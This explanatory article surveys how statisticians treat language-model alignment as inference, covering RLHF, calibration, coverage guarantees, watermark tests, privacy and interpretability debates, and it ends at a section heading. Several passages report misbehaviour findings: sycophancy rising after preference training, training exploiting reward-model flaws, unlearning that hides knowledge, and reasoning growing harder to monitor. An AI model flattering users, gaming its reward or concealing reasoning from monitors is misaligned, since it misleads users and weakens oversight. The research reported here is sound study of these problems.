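# How statisticians have reframed language model alignment as an inference problem

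## What it means to treat alignment as an inference problem

Alignment means making an artificial intelligence system behave as people want it to. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, most of this work developed within machine learning, where researchers change a training method and then measure whether the model's behaviour has improved. Since about 2023, a growing number of statisticians have described parts of this work as inference problems. In an inference problem, someone uses limited, noisy data to estimate a quantity that nobody can observe directly, and needs to know how far off the estimate might be.

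### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025), for example, splits "encoded" into "en", "code" and "d". *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and applies the function again. *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (Su, 2025) treats each step as a draw from a multinomial distribution, like rolling a weighted die with one face per token, and leaves the process that sets the probabilities as a black box.

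The probability of a whole text s, made up of k tokens, is then a product:

p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_k | s₁, …, s_k₋₁)

If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, it produces that text with probability 0.18, and a user who sends the same prompt again may well get different text.

Developers produce these probabilities by pretraining, in which they adjust the model's parameters, numbering in the billions or more, to make the text in a very large collection as probable as they can. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the usual size of the collection as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The objective does not include truth or usefulness, which is why Dobriban starts from the premise that a generative model comes with no guarantee of correctness or safety. Always taking the most probable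 token removes the randomness, but the answer can still be wrong.

### What post-training changes

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, produced George W. Bush's name and continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

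Post-training follows a language model's initial training on next-token prediction and shapes how the model responds. Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on examples of questions with good answers. In preference fine-tuning, they train the model on judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each response, for instance by comparing a final maths answer with the correct one or by running tests on code, and training makes successful responses more likely.

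The statisticians have given most of their attention to preferences, and above all to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey that is also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard procedure. Raters compare two responses y to the same prompt x. Developers then fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores responses, usually on the assumption that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores (the Bradley–Terry model). Finally they adjust the language model, π, to maximise

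E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the model's responses. The second is a penalty, with strength β, on the model's distance from a reference model, π_ref, which is the model as it was before this step. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the score is only an estimate, and unrestrained training may exploit its weaknesses instead of improving the responses. The whole optimisation can also be interpreted in Bayesian terms.

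The same survey translates alignment into statistical terms. A prompt is a covariate, a response is a draw from a conditional distribution, a preference label is the outcome of a comparison, and the penalty is regularisation. The terms match well, but the preference data have changed a good deal. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made the procedure standard, used about 100,000 preference comparisons by Lambert's count, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024. Much of what is called human feedback now comes from other AI models.

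For OLMo 3, an open model family, developers made 125,000 of the preference pairs without a judge, by pairing a preferred response from a large model with a rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter version through its training stages and found that the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the preference stage and remained elevated after the next stage. Training on the pairs scored by an AI judge gave a lower rate than training on the pairs made without one. If such data are treated as a sample of what people want, it is unclear whose preferences, if anyone's, they record.

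### Two senses of alignment

Su defines alignment as steering AI models toward human preferences, intended goals and ethical principles. Su argues that statistical principles belong in the design of alignment methods because statistical models can often represent preferences and ethics as quantities. Su's discussion of alignment includes learning from human feedback, privacy and fairness, while the same paper covers watermarks and calibration under other headings. Ji and colleagues group most of these topics under the broader label of trustworthiness. Statisticians who write about alignment are therefore often referring to a set of problems about whether people can rely on a model and its output.

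Researchers who worry about more capable systems often use a wider sense of alignment, in which a system is aligned if it does what its overseers intend, even where nobody has checked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asks for systems that operate according to human goals without unintended or harmful behaviour, and that remain under human oversight. Sometimes the overseers cannot check what a system has done. The institute gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers call the problem of rewarding the right behaviour in such cases scalable oversight.

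The word "alignment" has other uses that do not fit neatly into either sense. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls a system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it bought them believing that the person likes apples. The definition depends on motive, and Christiano concedes that nobody yet knows quite how to apply that idea to an AI system. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a usage at the other extreme, in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it, so aligning it means making it better at tasks.

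These differences matter for inference because they change what has to be inferred from the data. Raters' comparisons are fairly direct evidence of which responses raters like, but it is much less obvious how they bear on a motive, or on conduct in situations unlike any the raters saw.

### What a statistical account has to state

A complete statistical account of a problem has four parts: the estimand, which is the quantity someone wants to learn about; the sample; the model, meaning the assumptions that link the sample to the estimand; and the guarantee that follows if the assumptions hold. (A "model" in this sense is a set of assumptions about data, and need have nothing to do with language.)

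An example from Dobriban has all four. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to refuse to answer when a response gets a high risk score, but to refuse at most 5 per cent of the time. The estimand is the probability that a future user's prompt leads to a refusal at a given threshold. The sample might be 99 past prompts not used in training. The company generates a response to each, computes the 99 risk scores, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest. If a new prompt comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, leaving ties aside. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the five highest, so the probability of refusal is 5 in 100.

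The argument holds regardless of how the language model works, which is a large part of its appeal, but it requires the new prompt to resemble the old ones. The guarantee covers only how often the chatbot refuses. The quality of the answers it does give depends on the risk score, which the argument takes as given. Dobriban adds that methods of this kind are still mostly in the research phase.

Statisticians describe how such a procedure can succeed or fail using several terms from hypothesis testing. A null hypothesis is the claim that a tester keeps unless the data would be very improbable if it were true, such as the claim that a pupil wrote an essay unaided. A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, such as calling the pupil's own essay machine-written. At a Type I error rate of 1 per cent, a thousand honest essays lead to about ten false accusations. Power is the probability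 that a test detects an effect that is there, so a detector with 80 per cent power misses one machine-written essay in five. Judging a test requires both figures, because a detector that never flags anything makes no Type I errors but has no power.

Other terms describe how the sample relates to the world. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them, past and future together, would not change their joint distribution. Prompts that arrive at random from a stable group of users are exchangeable, but they stop being so if the product spreads from programmers to schoolchildren. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to fit or check a method and the cases to which it is later applied, as when a company sets a threshold on English prompts and then launches in Kenya, where some users write in Swahili. Misspecification means that a model's assumptions don't hold for the data. An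 analyst who assumes that all raters share one scale of quality has a misspecified model if half of them prefer short answers and half prefer long ones.

The last two terms describe two kinds of measurement error. Sampling error comes from seeing only some of the cases. If a language model gets 70 of 100 test questions right, its score has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 questions and the same score, the standard error would be about 0.5 points. Systematic error comes from measuring the wrong thing or measuring it badly. If the answer key marks 5% of correct answers as wrong, the score will stay too low however many questions the tester adds.

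### Four questions as inference problems

With this vocabulary, four everyday questions about language models turn into standard statistical problems.

| Question | Kind of problem | Estimand | Sample | Linking assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote this text? | Test | Whether the tokens depend on a secret key | The tokens of one text | Without a watermark, tokens are independent of the key | A chosen limit on false alarms |
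| Is this answer reliable? | Coverage | The cut-off that keeps errors to a chosen rate | Past prompts with checked answers | Past and future prompts are exchangeable | At most that error rate, on average over prompts |
| What do people want? | Estimation | A score for each response | Pairs of responses with the rater's choice | The chance of a choice depends on the difference in scores | Estimates approach the true score differences as comparisons accumulate |
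| Does stated confidence mean anything? | Calibration | How often answers given with, say, 80 per cent confidence are right | Answers with stated confidence and a mark | Marked answers resemble later ones | A margin of error for the gap between confidence and accuracy |

Each row makes the question more precise by narrowing it. In Su's formulation of watermark detection, a watermarked model chooses each token using a pseudorandom number that anyone with the private key can recompute from the preceding text. Text without the watermark does not depend on these numbers. A tester can check for this dependence without knowing the model's probabilities, but the test covers only one key. The null hypothesis therefore includes text from a different model without a watermark, as well as everything people write.

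An error rate that holds on average over prompts may not hold for medical questions. Estimated scores describe the raters who took part and the pairs they saw. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### The style of work with which this is compared

Machine learning researchers mostly judge progress by benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. After one group releases it, others run their models on it and publish the scores, often with the code, so that anyone can repeat the comparison and try to improve on the result. Su's examples include GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from pairs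 of anonymous models. Much of this work appears at NeurIPS and ICML, large conferences whose yearly deadlines keep the publication cycle short.

In a typical result that Lambert reports, the Allen Institute for AI updated only the post-training for the second version of its small model OLMoE Instruct, and the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. The evidence for the new recipe is this gain and the open release, which lets others examine it. Lambert's account of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, shows how builders can also settle whether a method works. The paper, published in May 2023, derived the method from the same objective as RLHF, but no clearly influential model used it until that autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate.

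The two styles overlap more than their reputations suggest. Su's bibliography includes a well-known watermarking scheme from ICML in 2023 and a statistical theory of such schemes from *The Annals of Statistics* in 2025, but it also includes work by statisticians on coverage guarantees from NeurIPS in 2024. Statisticians also hold their own gatherings, such as *Statistical Frontiers in Large Language Models* (2026), an invited session at the Joint Statistical Meetings that treated the statistical foundations of language models as underexplored. Su calls sharing data and code vital to progress.

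Researchers disagree, however, about how much formal statistics has to offer. *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, compares Su's paper with objections from the computer scientist Ben Recht and suggests that some of the disagreement may be about framing. Su asks in the title whether language models "need" statistical foundations, but argues in the abstract that they would "benefit" from statistical contributions, which is much easier to defend.

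## The case for statistical foundations

Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, posted his argument for a statistical approach to language models on 25 May 2025 and revised it in January 2026. He starts from two premises. The first is that language models are already statistical models, because they depend on data and their output is random, so statisticians can apply their methods to them. The second is that language models will remain black boxes, meaning that nobody will understand their inner workings well enough to predict what they do. Su uses this second premise to rule out the main alternative, which is to calculate a model's behavior from its mechanism, and concludes that researchers will often have to study how outputs vary with inputs.

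### Language models as statistical models

A language model's performance depends in a regular way on the amount of text used to train it. Su's example is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the text it is trained on. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove, and the remaining symbols are constants. A developer can train a range of small models, estimate the constants from their losses, and forecast the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. The forecast uses no information about the network's internal workings. Su would like statisticians to work on why the loss keeps falling as N grows, when classical theory predicts that improvement stops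 once a model is more complex than the data require.

Randomness helps in a different way, because whoever runs a model knows the exact distribution of each draw. Speculative sampling, which speeds up text generation, depends on this knowledge. A small, fast model with probabilities Q proposes a token x. The software accepts x with probability min{1, P(x)/Q(x)}, where P denotes the large model's probabilities. If it rejects x, it draws a replacement y with probability proportional to max{0, P(y) − Q(y)}.

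Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 while the small one gives it 0.8. The small model proposes "yes" 80 per cent of the time, and the software accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, which produces "yes" in 60 per cent of cases. The small model proposes "no" in another 20 per cent, and the software always accepts it. In the remaining 20 per cent, the software rejects a "yes" and always replaces it with "no". The output is therefore "yes" 60 per cent of the time, as it would be with the large model alone. The same argument works for any P and Q, however the two networks compute them. The technique saves time because the large model can check several proposed tokens together. Su notes that DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, uses it.

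Both examples are good statistics, but researchers at Google and DeepMind produced them. The examples show that statistical thinking is useful for work on language models. Su wants to establish the stronger claim that the models would benefit from the discipline of statistics.

The randomness premise also supports some parts of the programme better than others. Each token is drawn by a known, artificial random process, which the operator can switch off. Watermarking uses this randomness directly. Most alignment problems instead involve uncertainty about which prompts will arrive, whether an answer is true, or what a rater meant by a choice. Statistics can help with these problems too, but it would help just as much if language models were deterministic.

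One of Su's alignment examples shows why variability still deserves attention. Liu and others (2024) split a model's bias towards a social group into its average and its volatility, which is how much the bias varies between contexts. Alignment methods such as RLHF often reduced the average but increased the volatility. A developer who tracked only the average would then have recorded an improvement, even though the model's behaviour towards minority groups had become less predictable.

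### Why the black box might last

Su gives several reasons for expecting language models to stay opaque. The largest have nearly trillions of parameters, which have no straightforward interpretation, and companies disclose little about how they build their models. Developers adopt new architectures and training methods because these raise performance or suit the hardware. The theory comes later, if at all, and by then the leading models have changed again. Su calls this the hypothesis of perpetual black-box state-of-the-art models, and he dates the widening gap between theory and practice to AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current period of deep learning. He also cites the idea that some complex systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no simple rule predicts their behaviour.

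The argument from the pace of development is the strongest of these, because it requires only that developers keep changing models faster than theorists can explain them, even if people could understand the models in principle. Secrecy is a weaker reason because it obstructs outsiders but not the company's own staff. Irreducibility is a conjecture when applied to language models, and if it held, it would also rule out simple statistical predictions of single responses, though perhaps not of averages.

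If researchers can't determine the mechanism, they can still fit an approximate model to what they can observe and test it on new data. Su quotes the statistician George Box's view that such models are wrong, in the sense of being incomplete, but can still be useful. The data may include "any available intermediate measurements", so even though Su treats the network as a black box, researchers can use values recorded inside it.

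Differential privacy, which Su discusses under alignment, is perhaps the best example of a guarantee that needs no account of the mechanism. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. Developers achieve this by adding controlled noise during training, and the guarantee holds regardless of what the finished parameters do. The noise makes the model less useful, and Su says the trade-off is not yet good enough for commercial models. Machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular data without retraining, has no comparably settled foundation. Su lists even the definition of effective forgetting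 among its open problems.

### A mosaic, and the danger of arriving late

Su expects a "mosaic" of specialised frameworks for separate problems rather than a single statistical theory of language models. He compares the opportunity with genome-wide association studies, which search the genome for variants linked to a disease. Those studies led statisticians to develop methods for data with far more variables than subjects, and Su thinks language models could also lead to new statistical methods.

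The mosaic makes the programme robust, since a bad assumption about raters doesn't affect a watermark test. It is less reassuring for alignment, because guarantees about separate properties don't combine into a guarantee about the whole system. The properties also interact. Su notes, for example, that models that have gone through alignment training are often badly calibrated. The mosaic approach doesn't help a developer decide which property to protect when improving one damages another.

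Su ends the paper by warning statisticians against waiting until the field has stabilised and its problems are well defined. Younger computer scientists often have substantial statistical training and may solve the problems first, perhaps with less rigour. Better methods that arrive later may then fail to replace the ones in use, because a field shaped by engineering and business may have more than one stable outcome. Su also thinks cost is not much of an excuse, since many of the topics require only paid access to an existing model.

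The history of RLHF makes the worry about entrenchment plausible. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in *Biometrika* in 1952. Machine learning researchers later used it to fit reward models, and it became the default before statisticians had said much about whether it suited that purpose. Su's own examples give less support to the suggestion that computer scientists will be less rigorous. Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy at a cryptography conference in 2006, and it is as exact a statistical guarantee as any in his paper.

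In *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2025) recommended the paper as an overview but noted that it goes into little detail on any one application.

### Auditors and calibrators

Su's argument leaves open what statisticians should do day to day. Linjun Zhang, a statistician at Rutgers University, took up that question in November 2025 in the *IMS Bulletin*, the magazine of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. Zhang begins with three working assumptions, or "axioms". The first is that most recent breakthroughs in language models came from industry, because it has the computing power and the money. The second is that statisticians are better than many pure mathematicians at modelling noisy, heterogeneous real-world data. The third is that they are better equipped than many computer scientists to quantify uncertainty,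 draw inferences and evaluate formally.

Zhang derives one task for statisticians from each assumption. The assumption about industry leads Zhang to propose that, if statisticians are not going to build the next very large model, they can audit and calibrate what such models produce. An auditor, in Zhang's sense, tests whether outputs have a required property. A calibrator filters or adjusts outputs after the model produces them, or has the system abstain. Zhang thinks calibration is needed because a model's probabilities after RLHF are by-products of a complicated optimisation and should not count as true likelihoods. From the strength in modelling, Zhang concludes that statisticians should recast engineering problems as statistical ones, and from the strength in evaluation, that they should lead the design of benchmarks. These last two assumptions are a profession's description of its own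 strengths, and Zhang offers no evidence for them.

The audit extends to research that uses a language model as an instrument. Suppose that a hospital wants to know what share of its patients smoke, and has a language model read 100,000 sets of clinical notes. The model marks 22 per cent of the patients as smokers. Zhang's point is that this output is a variable measured with error, and that the error has to carry through to the final result. One remedy Zhang cites is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. Doctors read a random 1,000 of the notes themselves. If Y is the doctors' verdict and f the model's, the corrected estimate is

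(average of f over all the notes) − (average of f − Y over the checked notes)

If the model marks 23 per cent of the checked patients as smokers and the doctors mark 19 per cent, the model overstates the rate by 4 points and the corrected figure is 18 per cent. The confidence interval has to account for the uncertainty in the 4-point correction, which is based on only 1,000 cases. The correction works even if the model is poor, although a poor model makes the interval wider. It depends on the checked notes being chosen at random and on the doctors being right.

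When statisticians recast an engineering problem as a hypothesis test, their choice of null hypothesis can affect whether the test is usable. For watermark detection, Zhang's null hypothesis is that a text comes from the distribution of human language. Nobody can write that distribution down, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. Su's null hypothesis, that the tokens are independent of a secret key, addresses a narrower question and leads to a test that can be carried out.

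Zhang describes the statistician's role as central, but a statistician auditing a model needs access to it. Zhang proposes partnering with industry so that rigour enters the production process early. Under that arrangement, though, the developer still decides what the statistician sees.

### Criticism from inside the profession

Some statisticians doubted whether their field was ready for such a role. A panel held a town hall on statistics and AI at the 2024 Joint Statistical Meetings, the profession's large annual conference in North America. Donoho, Kang and colleagues published the record of the discussion in January 2026 as *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI*.

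The sharpest criticism came from Eric Xing of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Carnegie Mellon University. Xing said that statisticians had come to value rigour and elegance above usefulness, and that they relied on assumptions that rarely hold in practice. Language models succeeded even though engineers broke many of the discipline's habits by making few assumptions about the data, using low-precision arithmetic and discarding data points that caused numerical errors. Xing urged statisticians to work in areas that leading journals such as *The Annals of Statistics* and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* have not traditionally emphasised, including data engineering, software and the study of users. He also listed uncertainty quantification among abstract terms that can give researchers an illusion of understanding.

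Xing asked whether someone who has poured a glass of water safely 100 times needs to present the equations of fluid dynamics. They don't, but the example makes a stronger case for statistics than he intended. If each pour is independent and carries the same risk, 100 successes are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 3 per cent. That rate may be tolerable for pouring water, but a chatbot that answers a million prompts a day could fail 30,000 times daily. Even this calculation assumes that future prompts resemble the ones already tried.

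Xihong Lin of Harvard raised a more fundamental difficulty for the statistical programme. Lin said people readily agree that statisticians can help make AI trustworthy, but asked how they would do it. Few would want to draw inferences about trillions of parameters that have no clear meaning. The alternative is to draw inferences about a population, and Lin asked what that population is when the training data come from countless sources across the internet. Su's paper does not answer this in general. The mosaic offers a partial answer because a particular problem can come with its own population, such as next month's users of one product, but someone has to specify and sample from that population each time.

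Lin also gave an example of what happens when the sample and the population differ. Polygenic risk scores predict disease from a person's genes, and 86 per cent of the studies behind them used people of European descent. By Lin's figures, the scores are about 50 per cent as accurate in Asian populations as in Europeans, and about 25 per cent as accurate in African populations. More European data would have made the estimates more precise for Europeans but done little for anyone else. Preference data from a narrow group of raters carry the same risk.

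Lin first assumed that ChatGPT, with so many parameters, must be overfitting. Lin was nevertheless sympathetic to the engineers, who had made it work first and looked for reasons afterwards. Lin pointed out that David Cox did much the same with the partial likelihood, now a standard tool in survival analysis. The theory behind it followed about ten years later.

Several panellists blamed the profession's incentives. Abel Rodriguez of the University of California, Santa Cruz, said that academic hiring strongly favours people who develop methods, and that statisticians often lack ordinary computing skills such as version control. Bhramar Mukherjee of Yale repeated a familiar complaint that everyone wants to work on models and nobody wants to work on data. If they are right, Zhang's auditors will need training that many departments do not yet provide. Zhang was already experimenting with such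 training, and described in an earlier *Bulletin* article a graduate course on the statistical foundations of language models in which students had to use ChatGPT for their final essay and submit every prompt.

### How the work reached the journals

The statistical work first appeared at machine learning conferences. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues presented their watermark at ICML, and Huang and colleagues, including the statistician and computer scientist Michael Jordan, presented a statistical theory of watermarking at a workshop. In 2024, two groups presented coverage guarantees for language models at NeurIPS. The leading statistics journals followed in 2025. *The Annals of Statistics* published a theory of watermark detection, JASA published a paper on how RLHF distorts preferences, and the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B* published a method for detecting watermarks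 after people have edited the text.

| Work | First posted | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark | January 2023 | ICML, July 2023 |
| Theory of watermark detection | April 2024 | *Annals of Statistics*, February 2025 |
| Bias in RLHF | May 2024 | JASA, 2025 |
| Detection after human edits | November 2024 | *Series B*, 2025 |

Slow journals explain only part of the delay. The *Annals* paper appeared 25 months after Kirchenbauer and colleagues first posted their scheme. Fifteen of those months passed before the paper's first draft was posted, and the other ten between posting and publication, which is quick for a theoretical journal. Readers could use each paper from the day it was posted, so the journal date matters more for careers than for the spread of ideas.

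Statisticians then organised conference sessions and a special journal issue on the subject. At the Joint Statistical Meetings in August 2025, Su organised an invited session, the American Statistical Association's *Statistical Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). Zhang organised another, the American Statistical Association's *Statistics for Large Language Models and Large Language Models for Statistics*, with David Banks of Duke University as discussant. In December, the journal *Stat* published a special issue with the same title as Zhang's session. Su, Banks and Zhang were its guest editors, according to Stats & Data Science Views' *Statistics for Large Language Models and Large Language Models for Statistics* (2025).

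By the 2026 Joint Statistical Meetings, the subject had spread across the programme. The American Statistical Association (2026) listed Su seven times, including for a talk with the same title as his paper in the invited session of *The Annals of Applied Statistics*. A session on statistical frontiers in language models was scheduled for the next day. The day after that, Kaizhao Liu was scheduled to speak on alignment from statistical and game-theoretic perspectives, in a session listed under AI-augmented inference.

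Fewer people seem to be behind this work than the list of venues suggests. Su is an author of all three journal papers in the table, an organiser of sessions and an editor of the special issue. Publication in three leading journals in one year is therefore weaker evidence that the discipline is changing direction than it would be if three unconnected groups had written the papers, though the overlap doesn't affect the theorems.

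The line between statistics and machine learning is also hard to draw, and the two communities differ more in the work they reward than in what their members can prove. Three Stanford statisticians, John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, wrote one of the two 2024 NeurIPS papers on coverage. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, computer scientists at Stanford, proved a coverage theorem for the factual claims in a model's answers and published it at ICML the same year. The computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used a statistical argument to derive a lower bound on how often a calibrated model must hallucinate, that is, state unsupported facts. Zhang's references include joint work with the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth. A speaker's biography from MIT lists Su as an associate editor of both JASA and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

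### Whether interpretability opens the box

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network computes by examining its parts, challenges the black-box premise. Su responds in a footnote that such work takes a lot of computation, often yields only local or partial insights, and doesn't give a comprehensive account that would predict what the whole system does. That summary was reasonable in 2025, but results from late 2026 make it worth checking again.

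Much of the difficulty concerned neurons, the units in a network that each produce a single number. A neuron in an early image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks short of space pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which is called superposition. They therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles". He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A project Cammarata started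 at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Other groups found supporting evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model makes more sense when described by its output than by its inputs, because it promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author.

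In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the descriptions predict anything in a newer Qwen model. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. These results are much better than Su's footnote would suggest, and they go well beyond a few picked examples.

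They are not yet enough to predict what a model will do. Even someone who knew each neuron's usual job couldn't work out how often the model will give a dangerous answer to next month's users, because that also depends on the users. Experts disagree about how much Cammarata has shown. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internal computation. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent need not conflict, since one can label most of the components in a machine and still understand very little of how they work together.

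The percentages are statistical estimates, and they depend on definitions. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the share of neurons with one job varies with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, explain why such choices need tests. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently meaningful activity because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues report that several interpretability methods likewise give plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random. They propose treating an explanation as an estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives, which creates new work for statisticians. Tigges and colleagues do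 compare their results with random directions.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of direct practical use. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, away from the long-term goal of full understanding. Both shifts fit Su's expectation that insight will stay partial, though the teams may have had other reasons for them.

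Even partial insight into a model can reveal things that are not apparent from its inputs and outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped to show how. A tester who saw only the lower scores on cyberattack questions could easily have concluded that the training had worked. However, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the kind of data-driven method that Su recommends.

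Lindsey gives a further reason not to rely on outputs alone. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As less of a model's computation shows in its text, even a large sample of outputs becomes less informative about why the model acted as it did. Su's method can include measurements from inside the network, but his stronger suggestion, that approximating behaviour with statistical models is "perhaps the only tractable and effective approach", is harder to defend now than when he wrote it.

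## The case for building and comparing in the open

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks machine learning would have gone worse if researchers had listened more to statisticians. In blog posts from July 2025, he argued that the field advanced because people built systems, shared them and competed on common tests. Above all, he wants authors to release their code, data and models so that anyone who doubts a claim can run the experiment.

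### What Recht rejects

Recht criticizes "classical inferential statistics", a loose term for frequentist claims about performance on new data, derived from laws of large numbers and the union bound. The term covers significance tests and error bars. He does not reject statistics as a whole. He describes machine learning as statistical prediction, and he leaves Bayesian methods out of the dispute.

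An image benchmark shows how this reasoning works. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 randomly sampled test images. By the law of large numbers, its score should be close to its accuracy on all images of that kind. Hoeffding's inequality, a precise version of the law, puts the gap below 1.4 percentage points with at least 95 per cent probability. When researchers test k models, the union bound adds up the chances that each score misleads them, and the margin that covers every model becomes

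√( ln(2k/0.05) / 20,000 )

For 1,000 models, the margin of error is 2.3 points if the researchers chose all the models before seeing any scores. On a public leaderboard, they see the scores and adjust their models. If each new model can depend on one yes-or-no fact about every earlier result, the bound has to cover about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible models, and the margin grows to 19 points.

Read as a forecast, this suggests that heavily used leaderboards should stop being informative. In 2019 Recht and three colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a widely used image benchmark, by collecting new test images with the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones, so the competition had picked out better models. Accuracy seemed to fall because the new images were slightly harder, a systematic difference that error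 bars on the original scores would not have shown.

That result supports Recht's view that systematic error matters more than sampling error, at least for large benchmarks. It less clearly shows that the theory was wrong, since the 19-point margin is only a worst-case limit. Treating that limit as advice to stop reusing tests would be a mistake. Recht complains more broadly that statistical theory has repeatedly led to bad advice of this kind. Researchers adopted the Adam training algorithm and the attention mechanism because they seemed right and worked, without waiting for a significance test.

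He also thinks error bars add little when a test is small. If a model solves even one problem on a hard 15-question mathematics exam, that is interesting, and it makes sense to read the answers. This is true of capabilities, because one success shows that the model can succeed. But a developer making an alignment claim usually wants to say that a model rarely gives dangerous answers, and a handful of safe answers can't establish that.

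Recht himself accepts statistical tests for approving medicines. Deciding whether to release a language model seems closer to approving a medicine than to choosing between two network designs, so his argument against statistics is weaker for alignment than for guiding invention.

### Frictionless reproducibility

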